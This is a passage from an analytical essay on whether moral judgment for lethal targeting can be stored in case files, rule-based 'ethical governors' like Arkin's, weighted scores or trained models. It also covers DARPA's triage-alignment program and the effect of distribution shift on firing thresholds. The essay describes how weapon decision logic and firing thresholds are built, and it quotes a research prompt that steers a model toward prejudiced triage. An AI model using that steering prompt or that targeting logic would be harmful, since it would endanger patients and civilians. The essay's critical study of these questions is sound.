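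Hooker and Kim object that this approach gives no guidance where the ethicists disagree. The Andersons reply that machines should not decide such cases, and Hooker and Kim answer that not choosing is itself a choice. Both sides have a point in the road case. If experts disagree about the digger and the weapon holds fire, that is still a choice, but it is easy to defend while the road is empty and would be harder to defend with a convoy approaching.

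Researchers who try to make chatbots follow human values have taken up the idea of precedent. In *Case Repositories* (2023), Feng and colleagues propose that domain experts, members of the public and language models assemble a collection of cases to supplement an AI company's written principles. Quan Ze Chen and Amy Zhang tested such a combination in *Case Law Grounding* and found that both people and language models came closer to a group's own decisions when they could consult past cases than when they had only written guidelines. *Public Constitutional AI* (2024) proposes keeping the collection current. When a new case exposes a gap, its verdict and reasons are added to the collection, which is used to train later models. This would help with durability, provided somebody recognizes that the case is new, but the farmer's case looks like an old one.

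*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (Caputo, 2026) compares a language model to a judge. In Caputo's account, judges use precedents to find out what a rule means, and each decision makes the rule more specific. But past cases may support two readings of the rule equally well, and the judge must then choose between them by considering justice or policy. The two soldiers were in this position, since they agreed on every earlier night but still meant different things by "imminent." Recording the reasons for each verdict might show which meaning the earlier watch had in mind, though readers would have to interpret those reasons too.

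### Asking experts for a number

Someone competent has to give the verdicts in a case file. Statman, Sulitzeanu-Kenan and Mandel (2019), in *The Difficulty of Determining if Collateral Harm to Civilians in Wartime*, tested whether experts on proportionality agree. They ran the experiment with Michael Skerker and Stephen De Wijze, and the five published it in the European Journal of International Law as *Unreliable protection* (2020). The participants were 289 academics from 11 countries who had published on the law or ethics of war, 234 American and Israeli officers, and 960 members of the American public.

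All the participants read about two possible attacks in the same imaginary war, where one country had unjustly invaded another. The defenders could strike the invader's military headquarters, which had considerable strategic value, or a fairly small air base, one of three. Both were next to crowded neighborhoods, the opportunity would probably be gone by the next day, and there was no less harmful way to gain the same advantage. Participants who considered the target legitimate could answer that the attack was permissible only if it endangered no civilians, permissible with almost any number of civilian deaths, or permissible up to a number of deaths they named.

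Most experts avoided both extremes, which suggests that they understood the principle. They disagreed widely on the number:

| Group | Headquarters: median | Headquarters: middle half of answers | Air base: median | Air base: middle half of answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Academics | 125 | 50 to 500 | 50 | 15 to 100 |
| Officers | 50 | 30 to 200 | 50 | 20 to 100 |
| American public | 47.5 | 10 to 100 | 40 | 12 to 100 |

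A quarter of the academics who gave a number for the headquarters would allow no more than 50 civilian deaths, and another quarter would allow 500 or more. The groups were small (66 academics and 99 officers for the headquarters), but the spread is too large to dismiss. Academics and officers on average allowed more deaths for the more valuable target, which the public did not do reliably. Irrelevant details, such as a figure of 30 expected deaths in the description, influenced the academics and the public but had no detectable effect on the officers.

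This is a problem for people who want to store judgment in a specification, because experts do not share a single answer to put in it. An engineer could use the median, but no expert body has endorsed 50 or 125 as the right number, and the median would change with the choice of experts. American academics and officers tended to allow more deaths than their foreign counterparts and disagreed more among themselves. "Nobody can actually say what this number should be," Sulitzeanu-Kenan told the Israel Democracy Institute in *Study Reveals*.

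It is an equal problem for people who trust practice. If living with these decisions produced a shared ability to see what is excessive, officers with combat experience should have agreed with each other more than officers without it. Statman and colleagues found no real difference between the two groups. The systematic differences were between Israeli and American officers, although both learn the same legal requirement. Each army may have developed its own habits through practice without learning which habits are right.

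The experts also understood the principle but disagreed about cases, which is the opposite of what Jonsen and Toulmin saw on the commission, where members agreed on cases despite disagreeing on principles. Casuistry can partly explain this, because the experts did agree on the paradigm cases, where the expected harm was tiny or enormous compared with the military value, and most real attacks fall between those extremes.

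Both sides have possible responses to the study. Officers don't normally name a maximum number of deaths from a page of text, without maps, intelligence or a legal adviser. In a response published with the study, the legal scholar Mordechai Kremnitzer suggests that some participants may have valued the headquarters more highly than others did. Another respondent, Amichai Cohen, thinks the law is deliberately vague about what counts as "excessive" and protects civilians mainly by requiring commanders to gather intelligence, plan carefully, give warnings and investigate afterwards. Those duties are easier to write down and check than a number. But a commander who has fulfilled them still has to decide whether to attack, and Cohen's proposal doesn't settle that.

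*In Bello Proportionality*, a later paper by three of the experimenters, concludes that experts can offer little practical guidance on such numbers and suggests approaching proportionality through virtue ethics. That approach would focus, much as Aristotle did, on the character of the person deciding rather than on the right number. It might produce more conscientious commanders, but it gives civilians no assurance that two such commanders would spare the same neighborhood.

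### Choosing the relevant case

Even if experts agreed on every verdict in the file, a user would still have to decide which old cases the new one resembles. Any two nights have countless similarities and differences, such as a full moon on both or a change in the electricity timetable between them, and the user has to judge which ones matter. Tallmon, who admires casuistry, acknowledges that "ascribing relevance, per se, is an act of phronesis," Aristotle's word for practical wisdom. If so, the file helps people who already have some of the practical wisdom it was supposed to store.

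HYPO shows that engineers can partly get around this. The program needed no judgment to rank its cases, because Ashley had already decided which thirteen features mattered in trade-secret law. Those decisions are also a kind of stored judgment, and they worked in a settled field where published opinions explained the judges' reasons. Someone listing features for the road before the pumps changed might well have left out the electricity supply, and somebody would still have to notice when it began to matter.

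Case files can still help beginners. An apprentice who has read fifty well-explained cases will probably notice more than one who has read a definition, and can learn from the reasons which differences mattered before. But the files alone cannot supply the sense of which cases are alike, which McDowell thinks teaching sharpens.

Armed forces also have few good cases to put in a shared file. Courts examine only a small and unusual part of what happens in war, because prosecutors choose charges they expect to prove. According to Cohen, international courts had never convicted anyone for excessive civilian harm alone. In the few convictions that involved proportionality, the attackers had also failed to take precautions.

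Armies hold far more material, but they keep most of their investigations secret. In 2021 the New York Times published findings from more than 1,300 Pentagon assessments of reported civilian casualties, obtained through information requests and lawsuits. Most concerned the air war against the Islamic State, and none contained a finding of wrongdoing. The training material for a model or a young officer taught from these records would include many strikes that killed civilians but hardly any that the reviewers condemned. It would also lack most of the strikes that a careful commander called off.

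Secrecy also prevents the public criticism that Jonsen and Toulmin relied on in their answer to Pascal. The casuists published their verdicts, and rivals attacked the lax ones. When an officer relies on a classified precedent, only the few colleagues cleared to read it can object. Kremnitzer doubts that courts will ever supply enough rulings on proportionality. He proposes mock trials instead, in which experienced commanders, prosecutors, public defenders and judges would argue over different situations. An army could publish the verdicts and the reasons for them without exposing any intelligence. But the participants would be deciding each case on facts that someone had already selected as relevant.

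## Building the rules into a weapon

When software applies a rule inside a weapon, nobody interprets the rule at the moment of firing, so programmers have to define each term beforehand using facts that the machine can measure or a person can enter. Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, made the best-known attempt to do this with the laws of war. Communications of the ACM reports that he proposed the work to the US Army Research Office in 2006 and received $300,000 over three years. His *An Ethical Basis for Autonomous System Deployment* (2009) describes the result as an artificial "conscience" that keeps a robot's actions within the laws of war and the rules of engagement.

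### Arkin's design

Arkin begins with the set of all responses a robot could make in a given situation. Some are lethal, and some of the lethal ones are unethical, which for his purposes means that they break the laws of war or the rules of engagement. The robot must never make an unethical lethal response. Nobody can list all of these responses in advance, so Arkin describes them with constraints. Prohibitions specify when the robot must not fire, and obligations when its mission requires it to.

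Each constraint has a legal source, a plain description, a switch that turns it on or off, and a logical formula. The formula protecting cultural property, for example, is true when the robot has identified a target close to a cultural landmark. Constraints from the laws of war stay in long-term memory, and changing them takes two keys. Constraints from the rules of engagement go into short-term memory for one mission.

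The ethical governor enforces the constraints. It sits between the software that proposes actions and the hardware that carries them out, and Arkin named it after the device that kept James Watt's steam engine within safe limits. If a proposed shot fails the checks, the governor replaces it with no shot and reports which constraint was responsible. In symbols, it permits a lethal response r only if all of these conditions hold:

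- a commander has authorized lethal force, military necessity exists, and a person has accepted responsibility
- λ ≥ τ, where λ is the system's confidence that it has identified the target correctly and τ is a threshold set before the mission
- no prohibition is true of r
- at least one obligation is true of r
- D(r) ≤ L(n), where D is the expected collateral damage and L is the limit for a target of military necessity n

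The fourth condition lets the robot fire only if its orders require it. This is stricter than an American soldier's orders, which allow shooting someone who shows hostile intent. *Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems* (Arkin, Wagner and Duncan, 2009) defends the stricter rule because it makes clear to the operator what the robot will do. But under this rule the robot lacks a soldier's discretion to hold fire out of mercy or unease, since it can do so only for reasons that someone has written down.

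To check the last condition, the governor starts with the most effective weapon and tries every release position that would destroy the target. It discards positions that break a prohibition and keeps the one with the least expected damage to people and buildings. If that damage is too high, it repeats the search with a less powerful weapon, and if no weapon passes, it does not fire. The prototype rated necessity from 1 to 5 and allowed no collateral damage at level 1, low damage at level 2, medium damage at levels 3 and 4, and high damage at level 5. Arkin's group invented these limits for the demonstration. At level 5 they forbid nothing, although the treaty ban on excessive harm covers every attack, however valuable the target.

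Two other components deal with mistakes and responsibility. *Moral Decision-making in Autonomous Systems* (Arkin, Ulam and Wagner, 2016) describes one of them, the ethical adaptor, which uses a number to represent guilt. The number rises when a strike does more harm than the system predicted, and the robot loses the use of its weapons as the number passes set thresholds. The adaptor can also propose changes to the constraints, but these take effect only between missions, after the operator has seen them.

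The responsibility advisor works mainly before the mission. It requires the operator to confirm their training and tick a separate box to accept each obligation to use lethal force. It can also show them similar past missions with expert ethicists' verdicts. During the mission, a human can override a prohibition, but only after being warned and accepting responsibility for the override.

### What the prototype did

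Arkin's group tested the governor on a simulated drone with missiles and bombs. The control software proposed an attack on every enemy it identified, so that the governor would have attacks to block. In one scenario, enemy soldiers had gathered for a funeral in a cemetery inside the zone where the drone could attack. The governor blocked the strike because the cemetery counted as a cultural landmark.

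In another, an enemy convoy stood between a hospital, a crowded apartment building and a parked taxi. The rules obliged the drone to engage enemy convoys and did not prohibit attacking this one. The governor rejected release positions that would have damaged either building, then found one that spared both and permitted the drone to bomb from it, though the strike might have killed the people in the taxi.

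Both runs worked as designed and showed that a program can apply a prohibition every time and compare more firing positions than a pilot could. But the simulation supplied the most important facts, including who was an enemy and where the hospital stood. The group acknowledged that reliable identification was a major assumption.

Military necessity was also an input. The group rated it at 2 and described it as fairly low when setting the scene, but as moderate when explaining why the strike could endanger the taxi. On their scale, moving from 2 to 3 raises the permitted damage from low to medium. The cemetery result is also narrower than it looks, because none of the constraints the group listed concerns funerals. Those constraints would not have protected the same soldiers burying a comrade in an open field. The law might not have either, but a human crew could still have decided to wait.

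### Why Arkin thinks a machine could do better

In *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*, Arkin argues that a robot could do better than soldiers do, not that it would be perfect. His first reason is that a robot doesn't have to protect itself, so it never needs to shoot first when unsure of a target. This addresses a real cause of civilian deaths, the broad use of self-defense that Gaston's investigator criticized.

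Arkin also expects robots to have better sensors and to combine more information than a person can. They would feel no anger or fear, and they would not have to fit new information to what they already expect. He thinks this human tendency contributed to the US Navy shooting down an Iranian airliner in 1988. It may also have contributed to the mistake in Khowst.

His evidence about soldiers comes mainly from a 2006 report by the US Army Surgeon General's office on troops in Iraq. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Report highlights effects of repeat deployments on US soldiers*, the survey covered 1,320 soldiers and 447 Marines. Arkin quotes these results, among others:

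| Answer | Soldiers | Marines |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed that noncombatants should be treated with dignity and respect | 47% | 38% |
| Did not agree that they would report a comrade who injured or killed an innocent noncombatant | 45% | 60% |
| Had faced ethical situations in which they did not know how to respond | 28% | 31% |

About 10 percent of those surveyed reported mistreating noncombatants, by damaging property unnecessarily or hitting or kicking someone. Anger roughly doubled the likelihood.

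The figures are bad, but they support less than Arkin wants. Far more people failed to agree with the statement about dignity and respect than admitted to mistreating anyone, and the survey did not compare people with machines. More than a quarter of the soldiers and a third of the Marines also did not agree that their officers and sergeants had made it clear not to mistreat noncombatants, a problem an army could correct without robots.

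The argument from self-defense is better, but it only partly helps in the roadside case. A buried bomb threatens whoever drives past in the morning, and Arkin and colleagues would let a robot fire to defend other soldiers. The robot would still have to determine whether the man is burying a bomb. But a commander could send it to take a closer look, a risk he might not impose on a soldier, and that might well save the farmer.

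### The digger written as constraints

Suppose a programmer encodes the roadside rule for an automated gun at the base. An obligation requires the gun to fire if someone is digging beside the road, hostile intent is present and an attack is imminent. A prohibition forbids firing if a lesser measure would prevent the harm. The logic is easy to write, and the work lies in supplying the inputs:

| Input | Where it comes from | What a person must already have judged |
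|---|---|---|
| Inside the road zone | Camera and map | Where the zone ends |
| Digging | Motion software | Which movements count as digging |
| Combatant, with λ ≥ τ | Recognition software | What distinguishes a bomb-layer, and how much certainty is enough |
| Hostile intent present | Inferred from the digging | That nobody digs there at night for another reason |
| Attack imminent | Entered before the watch | Whether "imminent" means soon, or only that the attack will come unless someone stops it |
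| Lesser measure available | Convoy schedule | Whether leaving a bomb in place until first light is an acceptable risk |
| Military value, from 1 to 5 | Entered before the watch | How much stopping one bomb-layer matters |
| Expected civilian harm | Blast radius and positions | Whether the digger is a civilian |

Only the first two inputs are close to measurements. "Hostile intent present" covers most of what the soldiers on watch had to work out. Ramos describes a man in a second-story window who could be hanging laundry or preparing to fire. Someone or something would have to decide which he was doing before a governor could apply any rule to him.

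If no vehicle is due, the prohibition blocks the shot and the farmer survives, but if a convoy is ten minutes away, the gun fires. The adaptor then compares the predicted civilian harm with the recorded civilian harm. Because the system has classed the farmer as a combatant, both figures are zero and the guilt value does not change. To correct this, someone has to go to the road, find a shovel and no bomb, and enter that finding into the system.

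Writing the constraints could still do some good. The philosopher Daniel Dennett said that "computers force you to get clear about things." A soldier's card leaves "hostile intent present" undefined, but a programmer has to define it, and so may ask why nobody else digs there at night. A villager might then mention the pumps.

### Who supplies the judgment

Arkin's critics argue that the governor works only if people with judgment have prepared its inputs and keep checking them. The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that it is unjust to hold people responsible for a learning machine whose behavior they cannot predict, a problem he called a responsibility gap. Arkin's group responded by keeping opaque machine learning out of the ethical components. They quote Matthias's observation that with symbolic facts and rules "we can always check the stored information" and correct it if necessary.

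Code has a real advantage here, because an inspector who opens the gun's constraints can find the line that infers hostile intent from digging. But the line is exactly what the programmer meant to write, so the inspector will recognize the error only if they know about the pumps or think to ask. The same is true of the operator who ticks the box. The governor can make a mistaken judgment easy to correct, but people must first recognize the mistake.

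In *On banning autonomous weapon systems*, Asaro (2012) objects on legal grounds that applying the laws of war takes interpretation and human judgment, which he thinks the principles of distinction, proportionality and military necessity implicitly require. On this view, a number from 1 to 5 for military necessity records someone's judgment, and the weapon then uses it in an attack that person has not seen. Asaro wants governments to prohibit these weapons and invest in research that helps human decision-makers act more ethically. His objection doesn't rule out a governor that could only veto a human's shot, since a person would still make the decision to fire.

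Schieman (2024), who teaches at West Point, focuses more on what an engineer would have to build. *LAWS and the Law* identifies three difficulties. One is that laws mix several kinds of rule. A computer command names an exact condition and an exact action, while a moral rule such as "treat people with respect" covers countless situations. The laws of war include rules at both extremes and many in between, some forbidding, some requiring and some permitting. Arkin's two types of constraint fit the clearest of these rules. Arkin told Robohub that the reasoning "doesn't have to be deep because it is so explicit in many cases." That is fair for rules about hospitals marked on a map, but not for rules that depend on judging hostile intent.

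The meanings of words also shift. Additional Protocol I requires "all reasonable precautions" in operations at sea and in the air, and Schieman points out that this rule can be very restrictive or permissive, depending on how high a standard "reasonable" sets. Communities differ over what they call reasonable, so a programmer who fixes one meaning also chooses which community's standard to apply. Anyone who interprets the rules on a soldier's card faces the same regress of interpretation, but a programmer has to end it before the mission begins.

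Schieman's third difficulty is that nobody can apply the rules one at a time. The Hague Regulations of 1907 forbid killing an enemy "treacherously," which lawyers have generally read as a ban on assassination in wartime, though the wording hardly suggests it. The Geneva Conventions protect medical vehicles that carry the red cross. In some counterinsurgency campaigns, rules of engagement let soldiers attack unmarked vehicles even when they seemed to be carrying wounded people, because insurgents used such vehicles to recover weapons. A soldier watching one has to reconcile the local rule with the purpose of the Geneva rule, whereas a governor would detect no red cross and so apply no prohibition.

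Schieman grants that engineers might overcome these difficulties, since human brains already do. Language models have improved greatly since he wrote, and a current one could probably explain the problem of the unmarked ambulance. But putting one inside the governor would lose the feature that Arkin's group took from Matthias, because nobody can read a model's rules from its weights.

He also considers, with some sympathy, the reply that a weapon only has to comply with the law and need not represent its rules. But he worries that a machine trained on lawful actions would learn only an approximation of the ban on targeting civilians. The governor avoids this problem because it contains the ban explicitly, although it still needs information about who is a civilian.

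### Narrow missions and the rule of law

Arkin can accept much of this because he never proposed a robot that could decide every case. He aims for what he calls "bounded morality," and his list of unsolved problems includes turning treaties into usable code and telling combatants from civilians. In his group's design, commanders confirm the permitted area and target classes before the mission. A weapon that may attack only tanks inside a marked stretch of desert needs much less judgment than one that monitors a village road.

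This answer defends the governor by moving judgment to people, who must decide that the desert is empty of civilians and notice if refugees begin to cross it. The arrangement may still be worthwhile, because one experienced staff could set the limits for many weapons and have time to argue about them.

In *Autonomous Weapons and the Nature of Law and Morality*, the philosopher Duncan MacIntosh (2016) argues that the rule of law favors automation. The rule of law means that people live under impartial principles, but the officials who apply them are biased, weak-willed and easily tired. Programmers, by contrast, can take their time, have colleagues check the code and overseers inspect it for bias, and consult interest groups with different perspectives. MacIntosh gives the example of a government that wants to help one side in a civil war but fears that its allies would use any weapons it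 gave them for revenge. The government might spare more lives by sending autonomous weapons that it had programmed itself.

He also observes that people already divide moral work. Legislators write laws, police make arrests and judges decide guilt, and nobody expects a detective to be good at choosing a jury. A robot would therefore need to perform only its own part as well as a fallible person does. This is a good reply to anyone who demands complete practical wisdom from a weapon, but the system still needs that wisdom somewhere. Officials in a court can also catch one another's errors before the sentence, a check that is missing when a drone has lost contact with its operator.

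MacIntosh concedes that his case may presuppose a "rote" conception of law, on which officials apply unambiguous rules literally. On a "deliberation" conception, people argue over what ambiguous rules mean in each case, and he expects machines to take over only the parts that resemble parking enforcement. The bright-line rules in the treaties fit the rote conception, but the term "excessive" calls for deliberation. He also thinks the higher functions of law are easier to automate than perception. An expert system can diagnose an illness once someone describes the symptoms, but a machine has trouble seeing that a patient is in pain. The governor has the same weakness, and the decision at the roadside depends mostly on seeing what the man is doing.

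### Weighted attributes and the 88 percent rule

Recent work has replaced some of Arkin's yes-or-no constraints with scores. Akay, Tolley and Abbass (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Aggregation of Ethical Attributes in Simulated-Command*, want commanders to explore huge numbers of simulated scenarios without a person judging each one. Humans design the ethical measures, software sets how much each one counts, and humans then choose among the remaining options. Akay and colleagues, whose paper was partly funded by the US Department of Defense, add that an autonomous weapon could use the same method to decide whether to fire.

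Akay and colleagues assume that ethical attributes such as proportionality can already be measured. They weight each attribute by how much its score varies across simulated situations, reasoning that a measure that hardly varies does little to separate one option from another. In their example, casualties should count for less if they are high in every scenario. That makes sense for sorting options, but it could hide from a commander that every option is terrible. They acknowledge that these weights differ from moral importance, and rely on the decision-maker to have built importance into the scores.

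Their example compares two operational scenarios for an autonomous weapon. The first scores 15 for force protection and 4 for proportionality, and the second scores 8 and 10. Three ways of calculating the weights give these results:

| Method | Weight on force protection | Weight on proportionality | First scenario | Second scenario |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information content | 0.54 | 0.46 | 9.94 | 8.92 |
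| Difference from an expert's prior estimates | 0.07 | 0.93 | 4.77 | 9.86 |
| Difference from the other attribute | 0.50 | 0.50 | 9.50 | 9.00 |

The second method reverses the ranking, which Akay and colleagues take as evidence that human judgment matters. But the first method only narrowly favors the first scenario, and its preference flips if the weight on force protection falls below about 0.46. Akay and colleagues also say an attribute should count for less if its variance is similar across the options, but the first method gives such an attribute more weight, because its formula uses entropy, which is highest when the variances are equal. Subtracting each entropy from its maximum would correct this. The weights would then be about 0.38 and 0.62, and the method would favor the second scenario.

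The weapon in the example operates under constructed rules of engagement for use against a column of armored vehicles. One rule requires its classifier, the software that tells targets from non-targets, to have an overall accuracy of at least 88 percent. Akay and colleagues chose that number. They say it is based on validation against known targets, but add that this is "assumed for the concept," and they report no such tests. They also describe it as a figure already known from the model's development, which confuses a requirement with a test result. A minimum set at the classifier's own score could never keep that classifier out of service. The later calculations don't use the figure, so the example doesn't test it.

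Overall accuracy also doesn't measure what a commander most needs to know, which is how likely a flagged person is to be a target. According to the same rules, the classifier finds 75 percent of targets and recognizes 92 percent of non-targets. Suppose it performed equally well on people near the road, and that 10 out of 1,000 were laying bombs. It would find seven or eight of them and wrongly flag about 79 of the other 990. About nine out of ten people it flagged would be innocent, yet its overall accuracy would be almost 92 percent, comfortably above the minimum. Software that labeled everyone a civilian would be 99 percent accurate without finding anyone who was laying a bomb.

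An army could choose a minimum on better grounds. It could test how often soldiers make each kind of mistake on the same footage, and a commander could state how many wrongly flagged farmers are acceptable for each bomb-layer found. The commander's number would be a judgment about proportionality, and the officers and academics Statman and colleagues surveyed disagreed widely on such judgments.

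## Training a model on practitioners' decisions, and what happens when war changes

A programmer needs a definition of "hostile intent" to encode it, but engineers can train a model without one if they have a large set of decisions that good soldiers have already made. That makes training the most promising way to store judgment that soldiers cannot explain. But every example comes from the past, and a war can change faster than engineers can collect new ones.

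### How a model picks up unstated judgment

Suppose the base in the road example has thermal footage of 5,000 people near the road, with the watch's verdict on each one, fire or wait. The model's weights start out as arbitrary numbers. For each clip, the model computes a score between 0 and 1. The training procedure measures the gap between the score and the verdict, then moves each weight slightly in the direction that narrows it. After many passes through the footage, the scores fit most of the verdicts. The engineers then test the model on clips they held back. If it does well on those too, it has learned something more general than the verdicts it was trained on.

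The model may pick up cues the soldiers never mentioned, such as how long a person crouches or which way they face while digging. If those cues affected the verdicts and show in the footage, training can use them without anyone putting them into words. Dreyfus's argument about lists of instructions therefore counts much less against a trained model than against a soldier's card.

Training can also miss the assumptions behind a decision. Nobody farmed at night all season, so the footage contains no contrasting cases to show how much the soldiers' verdicts depended on that fact. The model could agree with the soldiers 5,000 times without learning the one belief that would have made them reconsider when the pumps changed.

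The engineers also have to choose what the model should predict. It will imitate the watch, including its mistakes, if they use the verdicts as labels. If they use the disposal team's findings instead, it will estimate whether the person was burying a bomb, which people can check. Those labels are harder to get, because a clip has none when the watch let someone go and nobody inspected the spot.

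### Howard's moral learners

*In Defense of (Virtuous) Autonomous Systems*, by the philosopher Don Howard, argues that learning could give machines something like virtue. Howard thinks Arkin's governor would be useful only in some settings, because nobody can write a rule for every contingency. He wants to supplement its rules with neural networks that develop habits of moral response, much as a child does.

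Arkin objects that a robot trained this way could not reconstruct a justification for its choices, and that its operator could not reliably predict them. Howard replies that people are somewhat unpredictable too, and that their justifications are mostly rationalizations. He sees no reason to demand more of a robot, and he expects research on interpretable AI to produce explanations comparable to people's.

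After a wrongful shooting, an army needs to find the cause, and a plausible explanation from the software helps only if it reflects what the software computed. Howard is right that soldiers often explain their decisions badly, but finding the cause is more urgent with a model because every copy relies on the same cue.

Copying also weakens Howard's answer to people who ask whose morality the robots should learn. He says we should value moral diversity among robots as we do among people, who learn from their differences. He adds that international law supplies a consensus for weapons anyway. But an army that loads one model into ten thousand drones has no such diversity. When one soldier mistakes a farmer for a bomb-layer, another may object, but identical copies would all make the same error. The legal consensus doesn't extend to hard cases either, as the experts' disagreement about proportionality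 showed.

### The In the Moment program

The nearest published test of storing experts' judgment in a model concerns medicine. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, runs a program on battlefield triage, in which medics decide whom to treat first. In its call for proposals, *In the Moment (ITM)* (2022), DARPA sought software that could make such decisions without a human in the loop. In one of the call's examples, algorithms across the entire force emulate a carefully chosen group of experienced decision-makers.

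DARPA picked triage because trusted experts disagree about it and, in its view, the hard cases have no right answer. The program therefore measures how closely software resembles people whom the armed forces already trust. Experts answer a series of "probes," mostly forced choices between a few options, which researchers design to expose an attribute such as willingness to take risks. Each expert's answers become a point in a space with one axis per attribute. The experts in a group need not agree, so their points may cluster or spread out. The software then answers the same probes and receives an alignment score, notionally from 0 to 1, for how close it comes to a particular expert or to the group. For its own evaluations, DARPA expected to use a pool of perhaps three to five people.

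Researchers first steered language models toward an attribute by describing it in a prompt. *Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers* (2024) includes a prompt for low fairness, which tells the model to favor patients of high social status or from its own group and to let its reasoning "reflect your prejudices." *ALIGN* (2025) describes a model choosing whether to first treat a thief or a person who had tried to stop him. When steered toward high "moral desert," the model switched to treating the person who had tried to stop the thief, citing that person's greater moral merit.

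A later method asks the language model for ratings instead of a decision. According to *Ethical, Explainable AI in Action*, by the program contractor Kitware, the model rates how strongly each option expresses an attribute, and the software then selects the option whose rating is closest to a target score. In an invented example, the model rates treating the thief's opponent first at 0.9 for attention to merit, and treating the thief first at 0.2. If the target is the score of a medic who has 0.8 on that attribute, the software selects treating the opponent first, but if the medic has 0.3, it selects treating the thief first.

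A system like this captures very little of a medic's expertise. It stores a few numbers that describe how the medic weighs some considerations against others, but not the medic's ability to recognize what a casualty needs. The language model supplies everything else, including the interpretation of the injuries.

McVay, de Visser and colleagues, in *Context-specific Pluralistic AI Alignment in Military Medical Decision Making*, report results with 64 military medical participants. They measured how far a person favors patients who were not to blame for the situation, favors members of their own unit, protects their own safety, and leaves current patients to search for more. On all four attributes, the steered software matched its targets better than unsteered software of the same kind, and the advantage held across different language models. When participants had to choose which system should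 make the decisions, they picked the steered one 85 percent of the time. Kitware lists 85 percent, up from 60 percent, as the target for the program's second phase.

This is a good result for steering, but because it compares one machine with another, it doesn't show how often a medic would hand the decision to the software instead of to a colleague. *DARPA's In the Moment (ITM) Program* (Turek, 2024) defines trust as willingness to delegate, and on that measure the effect was large. It was weaker in participants' ratings of how much they trusted each system. Those ratings correlated with alignment at only about 0.23, so alignment accounted for roughly 5 percent of their variation.

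In triage, unlike targeting, a medic is trying to save everyone on the list, and the scenario states who is hurt and how badly. The hard part of targeting is often finding out who a person is and what they are doing, which the person may be trying to hide. A targeting mistake can also kill someone who was in no danger, whereas a mistake in triage can leave someone to die whom the medic could have saved.

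A model can also match an expert's style and still be wrong. Two medics with opposite profiles would each tend to prefer the machine that decides as they do, so we cannot tell from their preferences which of them is correct. Under the First Geneva Convention, only urgent medical reasons may decide the order of treatment. If a medic, out of loyalty to their unit, tends to treat a lightly wounded comrade before a badly wounded enemy, software that matches the medic perfectly will break the law in the same way. DARPA can set this problem aside for questions that have no right answer, but there is a right answer to whether a man beside a road is burying a bomb.

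### New surroundings

A model that decides as well as the best soldiers today may not do so next season. Its surroundings may change without anyone trying to fool it, which is distribution shift. An enemy may study the model and change its own behavior to defeat it. Or people may come to think a different decision is right on the same facts, which is norm shift.

New surroundings can ruin a model without affecting its measured error rates at all. Take a detector that catches 95 percent of people planting bombs and wrongly flags 2 percent of the others who dig beside the road. In its first season, one digger in five is planting a bomb. Then farmers begin irrigating at night, and the share falls to one in a hundred. For every 10,000 people who dig, the results are:

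| | 20% plant bombs | 1% plant bombs |
|---|---|---|
| People planting bombs | 2,000 | 100 |
| Of these, correctly flagged | 1,900 | 95 |
| Others wrongly flagged | 160 | 198 |
| Chance that a flag is right | 92% | 32% |
| Overall accuracy | 97.4% | 98.0% |

The detector still catches the same proportion of bomb-planters and wrongly flags the same proportion of farmers. But a gun that fired at everyone the detector flagged would go from killing one innocent person for every twelve bomb-planters to killing two for every bomb-planter. An officer who monitored only overall accuracy would see it improve.

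Correcting for this doesn't require retraining the detector. If *s* is the share of diggers who plant bombs, the chance that a flag is right is 0.95*s* / (0.95*s* + 0.02(1 − *s*)), so anyone who learns the new share can recalculate that chance. The villagers could give a rough estimate of the share if asked.

The example probably overstates the detector's accuracy, though. Its 2 percent error rate comes from a season when nobody was digging irrigation channels. Since farmers digging these channels look the same as bomb-layers on the thermal camera, the detector might flag 95 percent of the farmers too. Only 1 percent of flags would then be correct, no better than choosing a digger at random. More footage from the same camera would not solve the problem.

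Ordinary weather can have a similar effect. Maven, the American military's AI targeting system, identified objects correctly about 60 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for human analysts, according to Pentagon data published in 2024 and cited by Air Force Times. In conditions such as bad weather or poor visibility, Maven's accuracy fell below 30 percent. These figures predate the current generation of models, so the gap with the analysts may have closed. The drop in bad conditions is harder to dismiss, because a better model still has to work from what the camera captures.

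### An enemy who adapts

Insurgents, unlike farmers, change their habits to fool a detector. If they learn that the software flags anyone lowering an object into a hole, they can send one person to dig and another to drop the bomb in as he walks past. New surroundings cause mistakes that nobody planned, but an enemy looks for a particular weakness in the model and exploits it repeatedly. The same trick works against every copy of the model. It would also fool some soldiers, but perhaps not all of them, and a soldier who finds the bomb can warn the others that night.

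Camouflage is an obvious form of this in Ukraine. Matviyuk, a Ukrainian drone developer, told Air Force Times that automatic targeting captures fewer than half of the targets because they are all camouflaged. This is one developer's estimate, and his industry also sells solutions to the problem, but it comes from the war where such software is used most.

How often developers must retrain these models is harder to establish. Matviyuk's estimate describes performance at one time, but a retraining schedule depends on how quickly performance falls. To measure that, a developer would have to run an unchanged model on fresh footage every week and note when its performance dropped below an acceptable level. The interval would also vary by place, since a new pattern of netting could make a week-old model obsolete, while a model used on a quiet stretch of front might stay useful for months.

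Retraining also lags behind the enemy. Engineers need correctly labeled examples of a new trick, and they get them only when someone finds the disguised vehicle or the bomb goes off. Human training lags for the same reason, but a soldier may need to hear about only one such case, while a recognition model typically needs many examples.

### When the standard itself changes

A detector gives a probability, and somebody has to decide how high it must be before a soldier or a gun may fire. That depends on how the command weighs the two possible mistakes. Let *p* be the probability that a person seen digging is planting a bomb, and count a wrongful killing as *W* times as bad as a missed bomber. The expected harm is (1 − *p*) × *W* from firing and *p* from holding fire, so firing does less expected harm only if *p* is greater than *W* / (*W* + 1).

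If a wrongful killing is 4 times as bad as a missed bomber, the threshold for shooting is a 4/5, or 80 percent, chance that the target is a bomber. The threshold rises to 19/20, or 95 percent, if the killing is 19 times as bad. In the detector's first season, a flagged digger had a 92 percent chance of being a bomb-planter. At those same odds, a command that raised its ratio from 4 to 19 would go from permitting the shot to forbidding it.

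The formula leaves out a lot. If a disposal team can deal with the bomb at first light, waiting does almost no harm, and shooting may be wrong at any probability. The law of war also doesn't reduce the protection of civilians to a single ratio. But any weapon that fires based on a probability has a threshold, which implies a ratio of this kind, whether or not anyone chose it.

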